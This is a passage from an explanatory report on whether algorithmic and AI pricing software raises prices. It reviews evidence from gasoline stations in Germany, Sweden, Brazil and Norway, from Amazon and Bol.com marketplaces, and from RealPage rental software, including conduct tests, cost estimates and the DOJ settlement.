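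Shell introduced a price-matching guarantee in Germany in 2015. Such guarantees discourage rivals from cutting prices, whether or not stations use pricing software. The study's data start in 2016, so the guarantee alone can't explain a change in mid-2017. But it may have affected what the software learned, and the same software might have had a different effect in a country without such a guarantee.

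### Known users in Sweden and Brazil

Friberg's Swedish study avoids the problem of inferred adoption, because the fuel companies had to tell the authorities which stations used which software and when. In 2022, one chain began to use AI pricing at eight stations. Three of them had stopped by February 2023. The AI changed prices far more often and in smaller steps:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
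| Price changes per month | 33 | 286 |
| Median price increase | 29 öre | 1 öre |
| Median price cut | 12 öre | 2 öre |

The AI stations changed prices at a rate of about 3,400 times a year, so the figure of ten a day is realistic. Their margins were 11 to 14 öre (a little over one euro cent) per litre lower than those at comparable stations. But Friberg did not weight these margins by sales. The AI stations charged relatively more in the afternoon, when demand peaks, so their average margin per litre sold may have fallen by less.

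The Swedish result is consistent with the German one. No other chain used AI, so the Swedish stations resemble German markets where only some stations adopted it, and margins did not rise in those markets either. Four of the eight Swedish stations started using AI in December 2022 and the data end in August 2023, which is less time than margins took to rise in Germany.

Three of Sweden's four large gasoline chains set prices using fixed rules from outside vendors. Evidence from two-station markets in Friberg (2025), *Pricing Algorithms*, suggests that these rules respond to price cuts faster than people do. Faster matching in Germany is therefore weak evidence that the software there had learned anything.

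Brazil's competition authority, CADE, investigated a company whose product, Aprix, recommends a daily price to each gasoline station. *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (Oliveira Neto, 2026) describes how CADE's economists compared Aprix's clients with other stations in the same municipality, using weekly prices from 2015 to 2022. Prices at client stations rose by an extra 0.5 to 0.8 percent for gasoline and 0.7 to 1.1 percent for ethanol. The economists called these effects low and warned that other factors could have caused them.

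The estimated Brazilian price increase of 0.5 to 0.8 percent is not much smaller than the average German effect of 1.3 cents a litre, which is 0.9 percent of the price if gasoline costs €1.40. The increase is much larger as a percentage of the margin. If a Brazilian station's margin were a tenth of its price and its costs didn't change, the margin would rise by 5 to 8 percent.

The Brazilian study also has weaknesses. The economists did not know when each station adopted, so they used early 2020 as the adoption date for all of them. They also had no equivalent of the brand instrument. If other stations in the same town followed the clients' higher prices, the comparison understates the effect.

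The way Aprix sold its product could also have raised prices. Station managers had to approve each price recommendation, and the company told clients in its webinars that "lowering price almost never pays off". A manager who took this advice might have stopped cutting prices even if the software had learned nothing about rivals.

In April, CADE (2026) approved a settlement with the developer, Aprix, without ruling on whether the conduct was illegal. Aprix gave CADE its source code, so CADE can check whether the software punishes price cuts, which nobody could do in the German study.

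### Coordination without algorithms

Gasoline companies have also raised prices together without pricing algorithms. Tveito describes research by David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos on Perth, Australia, where stations may change their price only once a day. The dominant chain began raising its prices every Wednesday, and the others followed on Thursday. Margins grew as the chain gradually made the Wednesday increases larger.

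Tveito's study covers almost every Norwegian station from 2004 to 2017. Four chains sold more than 90 percent of the gasoline. Prices jumped about once a week and then fell in small steps, much like the Edgeworth cycles in Klein's simulations. The largest chain began raising its prices first every Monday, and from the first week its rivals followed within hours. This made the timing of the jumps predictable but had no substantial effect on margins.

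A second weekly jump took much longer to establish. The largest chain tried to start one on Thursdays, but gave up after its rivals repeatedly failed to follow. About eight months after the Monday jumps had become regular, the chains began to try again. Over the next four years, 65 percent of attempts failed. The leader lost only about 0.6 percent of its market share when an attempt failed, while a successful jump could raise its margin by 41 percent for the rest of the week.

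Late in 2008, one chain took over stations from another, raising its market share from about 23 to almost 29 percent. A few months later, it began leading a price jump every Thursday, and the other chains always followed. Margins were 8 to 18 percent higher than in the earlier period, when attempts to lead price jumps were irregular, and the pattern lasted for more than eight years.

The German average of 15 percent lies within that range, so an effect of this size does not require software that learns. People can also use trial and error over several years. The Norwegian change might even have met part of the German test for adoption, because a regular second jump could cause a break in how often stations changed their prices.

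Sweden has a milder version of this pattern. The Swedish Competition Authority found that the major fuel companies closely follow the prices of the largest. *Competition in the road fuel sector* (Lundvall and Lindborg Lewis, 2024) reports that three companies made commitments after the authority suspected that published recommended prices were helping them coordinate.

Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that margins rose in a gasoline market when one company lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement. They argue that a company that can't see its rivals' prices can't react to them, which commits it to its own price. Better information about rivals therefore does not always raise prices, and the German result may depend on every station being able to see every other station's prices.

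Researchers could look for price leadership in the German data, which record the time of every price change. If headquarters were coordinating as in Norway, one brand would raise prices at most of its stations at almost the same time, and the others would follow within hours. If local pricing programs had learned to avoid undercutting, prices would rise at different times in different towns, depending on when the last station there adopted one.

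## Measuring the effect in online marketplaces

The German gasoline study could not show whether the stations' software had learned anything. Researchers know more about the software in online marketplaces, much of which is repricers that follow fixed rules. In a doctoral thesis, Bramante finds that commercial repricers are often less sophisticated than expected, but even simple ones can behave collusively in some markets.

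On Amazon, all sellers of the same product share one page. Most purchases go through the "Buy Box", the prominent offer with the purchase button, and Amazon usually gives it to one of the cheapest sellers. Many repricers are therefore set to price just below the cheapest rival.

Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016) made the first large measurement of algorithmic pricing on Amazon, in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*. They looked for sellers whose prices closely followed their rivals' prices, and estimated that only 2.4 percent of sellers used algorithms. *Price Stability and Improved Buyer Utility with Presentation Design* quotes their finding that sellers who use algorithms to keep their prices low gain "a large advantage" in winning the Buy Box. Repricers may therefore lower prices, but a rule that always undercuts rivals can also raise them.

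### How a fast rule can raise prices

Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* describes a retailer whose software quickly undercuts a rival by $3, whatever the rival charges. The rival can't become the cheaper seller by cutting its own price, so it has less reason to try.

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that this can raise prices without learning or collusion. In their example, two sellers have no production costs, and each one's sales are

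$$q = 1 - p + r$$

where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If both set their prices at the same time, each charges 1, sells one unit and earns 1.

Now suppose that one seller sets its price once a week and the other can respond almost immediately. If the slow seller charges s, the fast seller's most profitable price is (1 + s)/2. The slow seller anticipates this response, so it expects to sell

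1 − s + (1 + s)/2 = 1.5 − 0.5s

units. Its profit, s × (1.5 − 0.5s), is highest at a price of 1.50. The fast seller then charges 1.25, and both earn more than before:

| How the sellers set prices | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One responds immediately | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |

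If the fast seller's price were fixed at 1.25, the slow seller could earn 1.27 by cutting its own price to 1.125. But the fast seller would respond by charging 1.06, and the slow seller would earn only 1.05. The fast seller would make this cut even if it had no memory and no interest in future profit, because 1.06 is its most profitable price at that moment. The cut is therefore not a punishment, though it may look like one.

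If both sellers can change their prices equally often and neither commits to a rule, the price returns to 1. It can rise again if both commit to rules that set their own price based on the rival's. For example, if each seller charges 1 plus a third of the other's price, both end up at 1.50, the monopoly price in this market. If one seller cut its price to 1.20, its rival's software would charge 1.40, and the seller that cut its price would earn 1.44 instead of 1.50.

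Pricing rules can also raise prices by accident. Brown and MacKay describe a book on Amazon that one seller priced at 0.9983 times its rival's price, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 percent, until the book was listed at nearly $24 million.

MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, treat high prices that result from competition between algorithms as a consumer harm distinct from collusion. A competition authority that looked only for agreements or punishment of price cuts would miss this harm.

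### Allergy drugs at five retailers

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens to see whether large retailers differ in pricing speed. The data contain 3.6 million prices from April 2018 to October 2019. The paper anonymizes the retailers as A to E.

| Retailer | When it can change prices | Price of identical products compared with A | Estimated effect of speed differences on its price |
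|---|---|---|---|
| A | Any hour | – | +4.5% |
| B | Any hour | +6.6% | +10.1% |
| C | Once a day | +9.6% | +5.1% |
| D | Once a week | +28% | +1.9% |
| E | Once a week | +33% | +1.7% |

The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. After D changed the price of a product, A changed its price for the same product 13 percent more often than usual over the next three days, and B did so 34 percent more often.

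For the estimates in the last column, Brown and MacKay fitted a model of demand to the retailers' relative prices and market shares, then calculated what each retailer would charge if all five set prices at the same time. They did not compare prices before and after the retailers adopted the software. In the model, differences in speed raise the average price by 5.2 percent and profits by 9.6 percent.

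The large price gaps between retailers are weaker evidence for this effect than they seem. In the fitted model, E would charge 36 percent more than A even if all five retailers set prices at the same time, because more of E's customers consider no other retailer.

The model also assumes that fast retailers respond before their slower rivals have sold much. In the data, they took about two to three days to respond, a large part of a weekly pricing cycle. In the two-seller example, if sales are spread evenly over the week, a three-day delay would reduce the price increases from 50 and 25 percent to about 24 and 12 percent. The estimate of 5.2 percent may therefore be too high.

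The theory implies that one fast seller can be enough to raise prices, but German gasoline margins rose only where all stations adopted the software. Brown and MacKay suggest that either collusion or pricing rules used by competing stations could explain this.

### Undercutting and resetting on Amazon

Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* uses records from a company that supplies repricing software to Amazon sellers. The records show when each seller switched the software on, whereas the German study had to infer adoption from changes in prices.

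Sellers who started using a repricer cut their prices by 17 percent on average, and market prices fell by almost 10 percent. Musolff's online appendix tracks the changes for about 27,000 offers:

| Days since the seller switched on the repricer | Seller's price | Buy Box price | Seller's share of time in the Buy Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9% | No clear change | +5.7 points |
| 5 | −8.8% | −1.4% | +9.9 points |
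| 15 | −11.9% | −4.5% | +11.3 points |
| 30 | −13.7% | −6.0% | +9.5 points |
| 60 | −15.4% | −9.1% | +9.1 points |

A study of only the first few days would have missed most of the fall in market prices. Prices were fairly stable in the two weeks before sellers switched the software on, so the estimated fall is unlikely to be just the continuation of an earlier decline.

If every seller undercuts, prices fall towards cost. Vendors therefore developed resetting strategies, which periodically raise a seller's price in the hope that rivals will follow. Suppose that two sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to make. At price p, buyers want 20 − p units and buy from the cheaper seller, so the monopoly price is 10. The sellers take turns setting whole-number prices:

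- The undercutter always charges 1 less than its rival.
- The resetter also charges 1 less than its rival, unless that would mean charging 4 or less. It then jumps to 16.

After each jump, the undercutter follows to 15 and the decline begins again. The lower of the two prices falls from 15 to 5 and averages 9.6 over the cycle. Together the sellers earn 89 percent of the monopoly profit, even though they undercut each other at almost every turn. The undercutter gets 57 percent of their combined profit, because the resetter sells nothing while it waits for its rival to follow.

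This scheme requires one undercutter and one resetter. Two undercutters drive the price down to cost. Two resetters do too, because their rules don't let them punish a rival for pricing below the cycle. In Musolff's model, sellers meet in random pairs, so at most half of the pairs contain one of each. The average price across all pairs can therefore rise no more than halfway from cost to the monopoly price.

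In the Amazon data, when a seller adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and the market price eventually rose by 11.4 percent.

A technical problem provides further evidence that resets caused competitors to raise their prices. The repricing company's system sometimes became overloaded and skipped scheduled resets, mostly because of activity on unrelated products. On days when a reset went ahead, competitors' prices were 1.2 percent higher on average, and the Buy Box price was 1.9 percent higher, than on days when the system skipped it. Many sellers scheduled their resets for the early morning, when they had few sales to lose.

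Price cycles were rare, even though Musolff studied products with at least one seller who used a repricer. Exactly one offer for a product was cycling 1.5 percent of the time. The test misses some cycles because it is deliberately strict, requiring at least seven downward steps per cycle and at least four cycles in a row.

On this evidence, repricers have probably lowered prices on Amazon overall, while resetting has raised them in some markets. Musolff warns that prices could rise significantly if more sellers adopt resetting.

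### Two algorithms on Bol.com

*Algorithms in the Marketplace* (Wieting and Sapi, 2021) also found that pricing algorithms raised prices in some markets and lowered them in others. The study followed about 2,800 popular products for more than two months on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium. Buy Box prices were particularly high when two algorithms competed in a market with a medium number of sellers. Algorithms lowered prices in markets with many sellers and in those with only one.

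The high prices with two algorithms resemble the simulated results. But two pricing rules could have the same effect if they follow each other's prices, or if one undercuts the other and the other resets its price. Sellers may also be more likely to use algorithms for products that already have high margins.

Wieting and Sapi attribute the lower prices in single-seller markets to better management. An employee responsible for thousands of products can't adjust each price by hand, so some prices stay too high until software corrects them. If software also corrects such mistakes in markets with two algorithms, the interaction between the algorithms may raise prices by more than the overall change in price.

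### When sellers also bid for advertising

The studies above treat price as a seller's only decision. Amazon sellers also bid for sponsored positions at the top of the search results, and the cost of advertising affects what they charge. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) added an advertising auction to the standard simulated market. In its model, some buyers compare both products, while others consider only the one in the sponsored position.

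If all buyers compare both products, the sponsored position is worth nothing and collusion raises prices as usual. If all buyers consider only the sponsored product, competing sellers bid heavily for the position and pass on some of the cost. Sellers who colluded would bid almost nothing. Each would still win the position half the time, and without advertising costs their most profitable price would be lower:

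| Buyers' behaviour | Competitive price | Fully collusive price |
|---|---|---|
| All compare both products | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| All consider only the sponsored product | About 2.10 | About 1.80 |

Collusion can benefit buyers as well as sellers when enough buyers look only at the sponsored product. Zhao and Berman prove that, as the share of these buyers grows, the fully collusive price falls from above the competitive price to below it.

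The Q-learning programs charged 1.70 on average when all buyers compared both products. When most buyers looked only at the sponsored product, bids and prices fell well below the competitive level, and the programs' profit gain was only about 30 to 40 percent.

The platform loses advertising revenue but earns more commission, because lower prices increase sales. Raising the minimum bid doesn't help the platform much, because the programs respond by coordinating on even lower bids. Zhao and Berman find that raising the commission helps the platform more, and that buyers are still better off than they would be under competition.

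The programs had little chance to learn the market thoroughly. With 15 prices and 10 bids, each program's table has 337,500 cells, 100 times as many as in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment. But it makes only about 100,000 random choices in training, too few to try every cell even once. Poor learning may explain some of the low bids. Zhao and Berman assume that prices will be between the competitive and fully collusive levels, so they expect other algorithms to behave similarly. But in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, some language-model agents charged more than the monopoly price.

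Zhao and Berman looked for the same pattern on Amazon by searching for 2,382 popular keywords every three hours between April 2024 and April 2025. They used product rankings and estimated sales to work out how far down the results shoppers looked. They counted a seller as algorithmic if its price had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the market average. On average, 31 percent of sellers counted as algorithmic, compared with 2.4 percent in Chen and colleagues' study. Adoption may have grown since 2016, but the studies also differed in their samples and possibly their thresholds.

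Zhao and Berman found that markets with more algorithmic sellers had higher prices where shoppers considered many products and lower prices where they considered few. This pattern remained after controlling for product category.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* describes this as prices falling where algorithms are widespread and shoppers consider few options. But Zhao and Berman's study compares different markets and does not track prices before and after adoption, and they call the evidence correlational. Shared costs or seasonal sales could also produce a correlation of 0.3, so some sellers they count as algorithmic may set prices by hand. A more direct test would be whether advertising bids are lower where more sellers use algorithms.

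### Do these studies confirm the simulations?

In a 2020 article, Calvano and colleagues argued that field evidence suggests autonomous algorithmic collusion may already exist in some industries. The marketplace studies give only weak support to this view, as a comparison with the predictions of the Q-learning experiments shows:

| Prediction | Evidence from online marketplaces |
|---|---|
| Prices rise mainly when competing sellers all use learning software | Prices on Bol.com were particularly high with two algorithms, which may not have been learning programs. On Amazon, one seller's resetting rule could raise prices. |
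| Prices rise gradually after a delay | On Amazon, market prices fell gradually after a seller adopted a repricer. |
| The effect shrinks as sellers are added | Algorithms lowered prices in crowded markets on Bol.com, but prices were highest with a medium number of sellers. |
| Rivals answer a price cut with a sharp, temporary cut | Fast retailers of allergy drugs responded to rivals, but the estimates count price changes without measuring their size or direction. |
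| Replacing one seller's software disrupts high prices for a while | No evidence either way |

Fast rules and resetting can both raise prices without learned collusion, so the price increases in these studies are little evidence that programs have learned to punish price cuts. The price falls on Amazon do not refute the simulations either, because a rule that always undercuts is very different from the simulated learning programs.

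In a lawsuit that is still ongoing, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon in 2023 of using a secret algorithm to find products whose prices rivals tended to match. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of the complaint, Amazon raised those prices and kept them high once rivals had followed. Amazon rejects the allegations. If they are true, Amazon exploited its rivals' predictable price matching, which is closer to resetting than to what two Q-learning programs do.

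The laboratory results most relevant to these marketplaces are therefore those in which a learning program faces a fixed rule. In Xu's experiment, the learner raised its price to the monopoly level and the repricer followed, much as undercutters on Amazon followed a reset. On Amazon, however, the seller needed no learning program because the vendor had already built the strategy into the software.

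## Measuring the effect in apartment rents

In many American cities, competing landlords get rent recommendations from the same company, RealPage. Its software covers about 4.2 million apartments, roughly a fifth of those in buildings with five or more units. The Q-learning experiments do not model this arrangement, known as common-vendor pricing. Separate programs have to find a common price by trial and error, whereas a vendor that prices thousands of competing buildings could calculate the rents that earn its clients the most in total.

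Researchers also know more about the adoption of pricing software in apartment rentals than in German gasoline. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, identified the pricing software used at more than 9,000 apartment buildings.

### How the software recommends rents

RealPage has sold three pricing products. YieldStar and its 2020 successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), share much of their code. The third, Lease Rent Options (LRO), belonged to a competitor until RealPage bought it in December 2017. *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), a complaint by the Department of Justice and ten states, gives the most detailed public description of these products. Its contents are allegations, not court findings.

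According to the complaint, YieldStar and AIRM clients share their signed leases, discounts, applications and upcoming vacancies with RealPage every night. RealPage adds data from its other products, which cover more than 16 million units, including many whose landlords don't use its pricing software. It also makes over 50,000 calls a month to ask landlords about rents and occupancy. AIRM then works in three stages:

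1. Three or four times a year, RealPage trains forecasting models on millions of leases and applications. All clients in the country get the same trained models.
2. Each night, the software forecasts vacancies and applications for every floor plan, such as a building's one-bedroom apartments. If leasing is ahead of or behind the forecast, it recommends a new rent. To decide how large the change should be, it estimates how many leases the building would sign at each rent, using data from that building and from similar ones.
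3. A property manager enters a rent for the floor plan, and the software turns it into prices for each apartment and lease length. It charges more for leases that would end when many other apartments are also due to become vacant.

The government alleges that several features of the software favoured high rents. The software never recommended a rent below the bottom of a range based on competitors' leases, but it could recommend one above the top. It recommended increases when competitors' rents rose, even if the building's own supply and demand were in balance. Its adjustment for lease endings could only raise rents, and it applied even if a landlord rejected every recommendation.

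LRO worked differently. Its users typed in competitors' rents each week, which they took from public websites or got directly from competitors.

RealPage says that a building's own supply and demand are "much more important than a competitor's rents", and that landlords may ignore its recommendations. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a news report that managers accept 80 to 90 percent of the recommendations.

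None of these steps involves learning how rivals retaliate. The software's treatment of tenants who leave after a rent increase matters more. A landlord acting alone loses the income from all of them. A vendor that maximised its clients' joint profit would not count tenants who moved to another client's building as lost. Calder-Wang and Kim say it is unclear which calculation RealPage's software makes.

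An estimation error could have the same effect as a deliberate choice. If nearby landlords usually raised their rents together, the software could underestimate how sensitive demand is to rent, as the programs in Hansen and colleagues' simulations did.

### What a vendor would want to recommend

Landlords will pay for pricing software only if they earn more with it than without it. Harrington argued in 2022 that this gives a vendor a reason to recommend competitive prices, because high prices could deter sellers from subscribing. He also argued that higher profits for clients increase demand for the software, which gives the vendor a reason to recommend higher prices.

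The number of sellers can decide which effect is stronger. Suppose that a vendor maximises its clients' joint profit in the standard simulated market, and that one client cancels and sets its own price. The vendor then recalculates the best price for those that remain:

| Sellers in the market | Profit of each if all subscribe | Profit of one that cancels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.337 | 0.223 |
| 5 | 0.169 | 0.146 |
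| 10 | 0.098 | 0.116 |

If one of two sellers cancels, the vendor has nobody left to coordinate, and both sellers return to competitive profits. But when there are ten sellers, the other nine still keep their prices fairly high, so the one that cancels can undercut them and earn 18 percent more than before.

Most apartment markets have many landlords, so software that only helped them coordinate rents would be hard to sell. But landlords may also subscribe for better forecasts, and they may not know what they would earn without the software. In its complaint, the Department of Justice says that some landlords asked RealPage whether nearby buildings used its products before subscribing. A landlord would have reason to ask this whether it wanted coordinated rents or just better local data.

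### Rents in the recession and the recovery

Calder-Wang and Kim compiled their list of users by hand from archived industry surveys, vendors' press releases and landlords' social media. They combined the list with annual asking rents and occupancy rates from 2005 to 2019 for about 37,000 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019, a quarter of the buildings and a third of the apartments used pricing software. Because the data include only each building's 2019 manager, they probably counted some buildings as users too early, which would make the measured effects smaller.

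The software could affect rents by helping landlords react faster to changes in demand, by coordinating their rents, or both. Calder-Wang and Kim work out what each would look like in the data:

| What the software does | Users' rents compared with non-users' | Users' occupancy compared with non-users' | Change for users as more neighbours adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts faster, in a recession | Lower | Higher | Rents and occupancy both fall |
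| Reacts faster, in a recovery | Higher | Lower | Rents and occupancy both rise |
| Coordinates rents | The same or higher | Lower | Rents rise and occupancy falls |

The first comparison was between buildings that used the pricing software and buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area that did not. In 2009, adopting the software lowered rents by about 3.7 percent. In 2015, it raised rents by 2.7 percent and lowered occupancy by 0.7 percentage points.

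The lower rents in 2009 are good evidence that the software made landlords more responsive, because coordination would have raised rents. They also fit poorly with the marketing quoted in the complaint, in which RealPage promised to help landlords "avoid the race to the bottom in down markets". The evidence on occupancy in the recession is weaker, because the main estimate for 2009 is an increase of 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

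The higher rents in the recovery could reflect faster reactions or coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore compared neighbourhoods within the same metropolitan area. As the share of apartments using YieldStar in a census tract rises from zero to 100 percent, YieldStar users' rents rise by about 4 percent and their occupancy falls by 4 percentage points. For LRO, rents rise by about 7 percent and occupancy falls by 5.6 percentage points. Users of one product did not charge significantly more where the other product was common.

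Coordination would produce this pattern, but the YieldStar result is not statistically significant when the researchers use larger neighbourhoods. New construction could also explain the pattern. Developers build in neighbourhoods where demand is growing, and new buildings are more likely to use pricing software. Even without coordination, rents in those neighbourhoods could rise while occupancy fell because many new apartments were still waiting for tenants.

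### How the conduct test works

To separate coordination from other explanations, Calder-Wang and Kim ran a conduct test on data from ten cities. The test compares how well competition and joint profit maximisation explain the observed rents.

They began by estimating how renters choose between apartments, using rents, occupancy and census data on household income, size and age. If rent rises by 1 percent at only one building, that building loses about 3.3 percent of its tenants on average. About 79 percent of those who leave move to housing outside the dataset, such as small rental buildings. Large apartment buildings therefore compete with a lot of housing that RealPage does not price.

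Next, they calculated the markup (rent minus running costs) that each building would charge under each model. In the competitive model, owners care only about their own profit, while in the coordinated model they care just as much about the profits of other owners who use the same product. Subtracting each model's markup from the actual rent gives the running cost which that model implies.

The test then compares how plausible each model's implied costs are. Suppose two buildings face equally close competition and differ only in their competitors' software. Building A's closest competitors use the same product as it does, while building B's do not. A charges $1,800 and B charges $1,770. The competitive model predicts the same markup for both, so it implies that A costs $30 more to run. The coordinated model can attribute the $30 to a higher markup at A.

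One pair of buildings can't establish coordination, because building A might cost more to run. But if the competitive model fits the rents only by assuming unusually high costs wherever similar nearby buildings use the same pricing software, coordination is the better explanation. This reasoning assumes that a building's unexplained costs are unrelated to how similar its competitors are.

In the results below, a positive number favours coordination, and a number above 1.96 is statistically significant:

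| Landlords tested for full coordination | Years | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage users with each other | 2009–2017 | 2.82 |
| LRO users with each other | 2009–2017 | 2.21 |
| All users after RealPage bought LRO | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |
| RealPage users with LRO users | 2009–2017 | 0.46 |

The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the first two tests, 2.93 and 2.67, but the conclusion is the same. The test favours joint profit maximisation among users of each product before the merger. It finds no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups of users, though this does not prove that they competed. A test for only slight coordination between the two groups gave a statistic of 1.92, just short of significance.

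Shared ownership does not seem to explain the result, which holds when the researchers treat all buildings with the same manager as one firm. Software use is also far more concentrated than ownership. On a standard concentration index that runs from 0 to 10,000, Seattle scores 61 for owners, 287 for managers and 2,796 for pricing software.

The merger might have provided a further test. If a shared vendor coordinates its clients, rents should have risen most in areas where RealPage and LRO had previously split the market. Calder-Wang and Kim found no such effect, but RealPage kept the two products separate, so the merger may have had no effect to detect.

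The test favours coordination for both YieldStar and LRO, and the neighbourhood effects are larger for LRO. This is puzzling because LRO's users entered competitors' rents themselves. If pooling landlords' private data had caused the coordination, the evidence should be much stronger for YieldStar. LRO's formula may have produced coordinated rents in another way, or the test result may reflect something else that LRO's users had in common.

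A conduct test shows only which of two models fits better, so the better one may still be wrong. Calder-Wang and Kim list several other ways rents could have ended up too high, including errors in estimating demand and software that ignores competitors' reactions. In slides for a February 2026 conference, they describe their results as "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

### Why estimates of the cost differ

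Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $24.90 a month to the average user's markup in 2019, or 1.4 percent of rent. They apply this to 4.2 million apartments and put the total at about $1.5 billion a year. But $25 a month for 4.2 million apartments comes to only $1.26 billion a year.

Their slides give a much higher figure, $53 a month, which the paper calculates for a hypothetical case where RealPage fully coordinated the users of both products after the merger. The conduct test showed no significant evidence of full coordination in that period, so $25 is the better-supported estimate. That estimate leaves out any rent increases by non-users, who can charge more when their competitors do.

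In 2024, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that coordination cost renters $70 a month per apartment, or 4 percent of rent, and $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The total implies about 4.5 million apartments, so most of the difference from Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate comes from the cost per apartment. The council assumed that coordination was taking place, citing an earlier draft of their paper, and did not test for it.

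The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* explains the method. The earlier draft had estimated that a 1 percent rent increase costs a single building 4.79 percent of its tenants, but costs all apartment buildings together only 1.93 percent if they all raise rents. For landlords who share a product, the council took a point on a straight line between the two. If 20 percent of apartments use the product, the loss is

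4.79 − 0.20 × (4.79 − 1.93) ≈ 4.22 percent

The 2026 version of the paper has lower figures, 3.26 and 1.30 percent, but using them would make the council's estimate larger. The gap comes mainly from assumptions about where tenants go. The straight line implies that 12 of every 100 tenants who leave a building move to another that uses the same product. The 2026 paper reports that only 21 of every 100 move to any other building in the data. If a fifth of those buildings use the same product, about 4 of every 100 tenants would move to one of them.

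| Calculation, with 20 percent of apartments using the product | Cost of coordination as a share of rent |
|---|---|
| White House method, 2024 figures | 3.6% |
| White House method, 2026 figures | 6.0% |
| White House method, with 4 in 100 tenants moving to the same product | 1.9% |
| Calder-Wang and Kim's published result | 1.4% |

Coordination is less profitable when few tenants move between clients' buildings, because each landlord gains less from its competitors' higher rents. The remaining difference between 1.9 and 1.4 percent arises partly because the council recalculated what rents would be under competition, while Calder-Wang and Kim compared markups at actual rents.

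However, two figures in the 2026 paper are not quite consistent. A loss of 1.30 percent when all buildings raise rents implies that about 60 of every 100 departing tenants move to another building in the data, not 21. The paper may define the two figures differently. If 60 is more accurate, the $25 estimate is too low.

### Could shared information explain the higher rents?

Sharing data can raise the average rent without any collusion. Suppose that two competing landlords have no running costs, and that each signs

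$$q = a - p + r$$

leases a month, where p is its own rent and r is its competitor's, both in hundreds of dollars. Demand, a, is 5 in a weak month and 15 in a strong one, with equal odds. If the landlords can't tell which kind of month it is, each charges $1,000. If shared data tell them, competition leads each to charge $500 in a weak month and $1,500 in a strong one. They sign three times as many leases in strong months, so the average rent per lease rises from $1,000 to $1,250.

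This could explain some of the higher rents in the recovery, but it explains the result of the conduct test less convincingly. The competitive model in that test already assumes that landlords know the demand for their apartments, so better information should have made users' rents fit it more closely.

The test does not cover the more complicated ways that partial information can affect rents. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are developing a method for these cases. They calculate the range of running costs consistent with competition, whatever the landlords know about demand and each other. If actual costs lie outside that range, information alone cannot explain the rents, and landlords would need something like the threat of punishment to sustain them.

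The comparison between products also suggests that information sharing does not fully explain the rent increases. LRO users pooled much less private data than YieldStar users, but their rents rose at least as much where their product was common.

### Do nearly full buildings leave little to gain?

Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, argue that landlords have little to gain from coordination because apartment buildings are nearly full. A full building can't take in tenants who leave a competitor, so it puts little pressure on the competitor's rent even without coordination. Average US occupancy was 94.3 percent in February 2026.

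The argument rests on a model in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* (Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, 2026). Renters arrive at random and stay for uncertain periods, and landlords set rents knowing either only their own occupancy or everyone's. Sharing occupancy data lowers rents in this model, because landlords compete harder when their competitors have empty apartments. Doane and colleagues say better forecasts should also lower rents, because landlords have less reason to hold an apartment empty in the hope of a higher-paying tenant. Froeb and Tschantz disclose that they have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

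Calder-Wang and Kim's data suggest that capacity is a weaker constraint than this. The average building that uses pricing software has 265 apartments, about 22 of them empty. If it raised its rent by 1 percent, it would lose about eight tenants, and fewer than two of them would move to another building in the data. The average building without the software has about 11 empty apartments, so it could usually house them. Some of those apartments may be the wrong size or already promised to someone, so the constraint could still matter in the fullest buildings.

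The model's predictions about shared data and forecasts do not match the data well either. After 2012, the software's users had higher rents and lower occupancy, the opposite of what should have happened if it mainly lowered rents and filled buildings. Economic theory does not settle the matter, because in other models with limited capacity, sharing information about unsold stock raises prices and profits without collusion.

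The estimated effect is small, about 1.5 percent of rent, as Doane and colleagues say. But they contrast it with a 28 percent increase in German gasoline margins, which is a percentage of the margin. As a share of the price, the increase in German markets where all stations adopted algorithmic pricing was about 2 percent.

### What the litigation has established

Renters began suing RealPage and landlords in October 2022, and the Justice Department followed in August 2024. In November 2025 the department and RealPage agreed to a settlement. According to the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), it involved no trial, no ruling on any fact or point of law and no admission by RealPage. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the main terms:

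- When recommending a rent, the software may use only the landlord's own data and public data. There are narrow exceptions for older market surveys and for buildings with too little history, which may borrow data from a different metropolitan area.
- RealPage may train its models on landlords' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- The current models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas. New models trained on private data may not distinguish between places within the country at all.
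- If the software can recommend rents above the range of competitors' rents, it must be able to go below that range by the same percentage. The landlord chooses the percentage.
- RealPage may not require landlords to accept its recommendations or reward them for doing so.

A monitor will check compliance for at least three years. The settlement lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four.

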